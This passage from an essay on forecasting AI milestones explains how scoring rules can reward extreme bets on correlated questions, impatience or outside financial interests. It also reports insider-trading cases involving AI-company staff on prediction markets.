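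Another approach is to reward forecasters for cooperating. Lichtendahl and Winkler designed joint scoring rules under which forecasters share the proceeds, and proved them strictly proper. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying each person for their own score plus the group's, which would encourage people to share information. The organiser then can't fix the total prize money in advance, which few funders would like.

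### One bet on the pace of AI

Exaggeration is more tempting with AI milestones because so many of them depend on a common factor. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 who faced many questions about US politics in 2025 and thought the presidential election was a toss-up. Picking one winner and answering every question as if that candidate had won would earn an excellent score half the time, giving the forecaster a much better chance of topping a benchmark than calibrated forecasts would.

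An AI version could have ten milestones that depend on whether progress is fast or slow. Suppose the probability of fast progress is 30%, and each milestone has a 90% chance of being reached if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. The honest probability for each milestone is then 41%. Suppose 20 rivals all report 41%.

| Report for every milestone | Expected Brier loss per milestone | Chance of first place |
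|---|---|---|
| 41%, the honest forecast | 0.242 | 5%, by a draw among 21 |
| 90%, a bet on fast progress | 0.482 | 30% |
| 20%, a bet on slow progress | 0.286 | 62% |

Both bets are worse forecasts but much more likely to win. If progress is fast, someone who bet on it will probably top the leaderboard, and readers may then trust that person's next forecasts too much. Adding milestones doesn't help if they depend on the same scenario.

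*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that forecasters who prefer earlier rewards also have a reason to misreport under a proper rule. For AI milestones, usually only a "yes" can come early. Suppose a "yes" would come in June and a "no" in December. A forecaster thinks "yes" is 40% likely and values a reward in December at half as much as one in June. Under the Brier score, their best report is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 57%. This incentive comes from the forecaster's own impatience, so it remains even if the platform fixes how it handles early resolution. Sempere and Lawsen quote a user in the top 1% of the site CSET-Foretell who expected points if a question about an antitrust lawsuit resolved "yes". A "no" would probably take five years, and by then, the user wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

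### Forecasters who work at the labs

People who work at AI companies can know the answer to a question before anyone else. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, reports that OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes an earlier episode in which several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. Those trades are suspicious, but they don't prove that the traders had inside information.

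US authorities have also charged a Google security engineer with using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). The bets were on what people searched for on Google, not on AI milestones. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that the engineer's lawyers have asked the court to dismiss the charges.

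Under a proper rule, an insider with no other interests still does best by reporting honestly. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that prediction markets have courted insiders for the information their bets provide. But a ranking that includes insiders measures access as well as skill, and outsiders may stop taking part if they expect to lose to people who already know the answer.

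A forecaster's interests outside the contest are harder to handle. Suppose a forecaster must pay $100 for each point of Brier loss, but owns shares that gain 50 cents for each percentage point added to the published probability. If they believe the probability is 40%, they maximize their expected payoff by reporting 65%. Raising the stake to $1,000 a point lowers that report to 42.5%. Forecasting prizes are usually small compared with what an employee's shares or reputation may be worth, so the rule may have little influence on what a lab's own staff say in public.

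Some forecasters can also change the outcome, and an honest forecast has a lower expected Brier loss when the outcome is more certain. A manager who could postpone a release until 2028 could forecast 0% for 2027 and get a perfect score. The forecast would be honest, but the rule would have rewarded the manager for delaying the milestone. None of the cases above involved anyone moving a release or a benchmark test to win a bet. There is already a milder public example, in which OpenAI relied on its own measurements when it reported reaching its goal of a research intern.

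Eli Lifland stayed off the leaderboard of the survey he scored, which is a good model for anyone who can affect a result or its resolution. Organisers could still publish such people's forecasts, which may be the best informed, but exclude them from the ranking and prizes.
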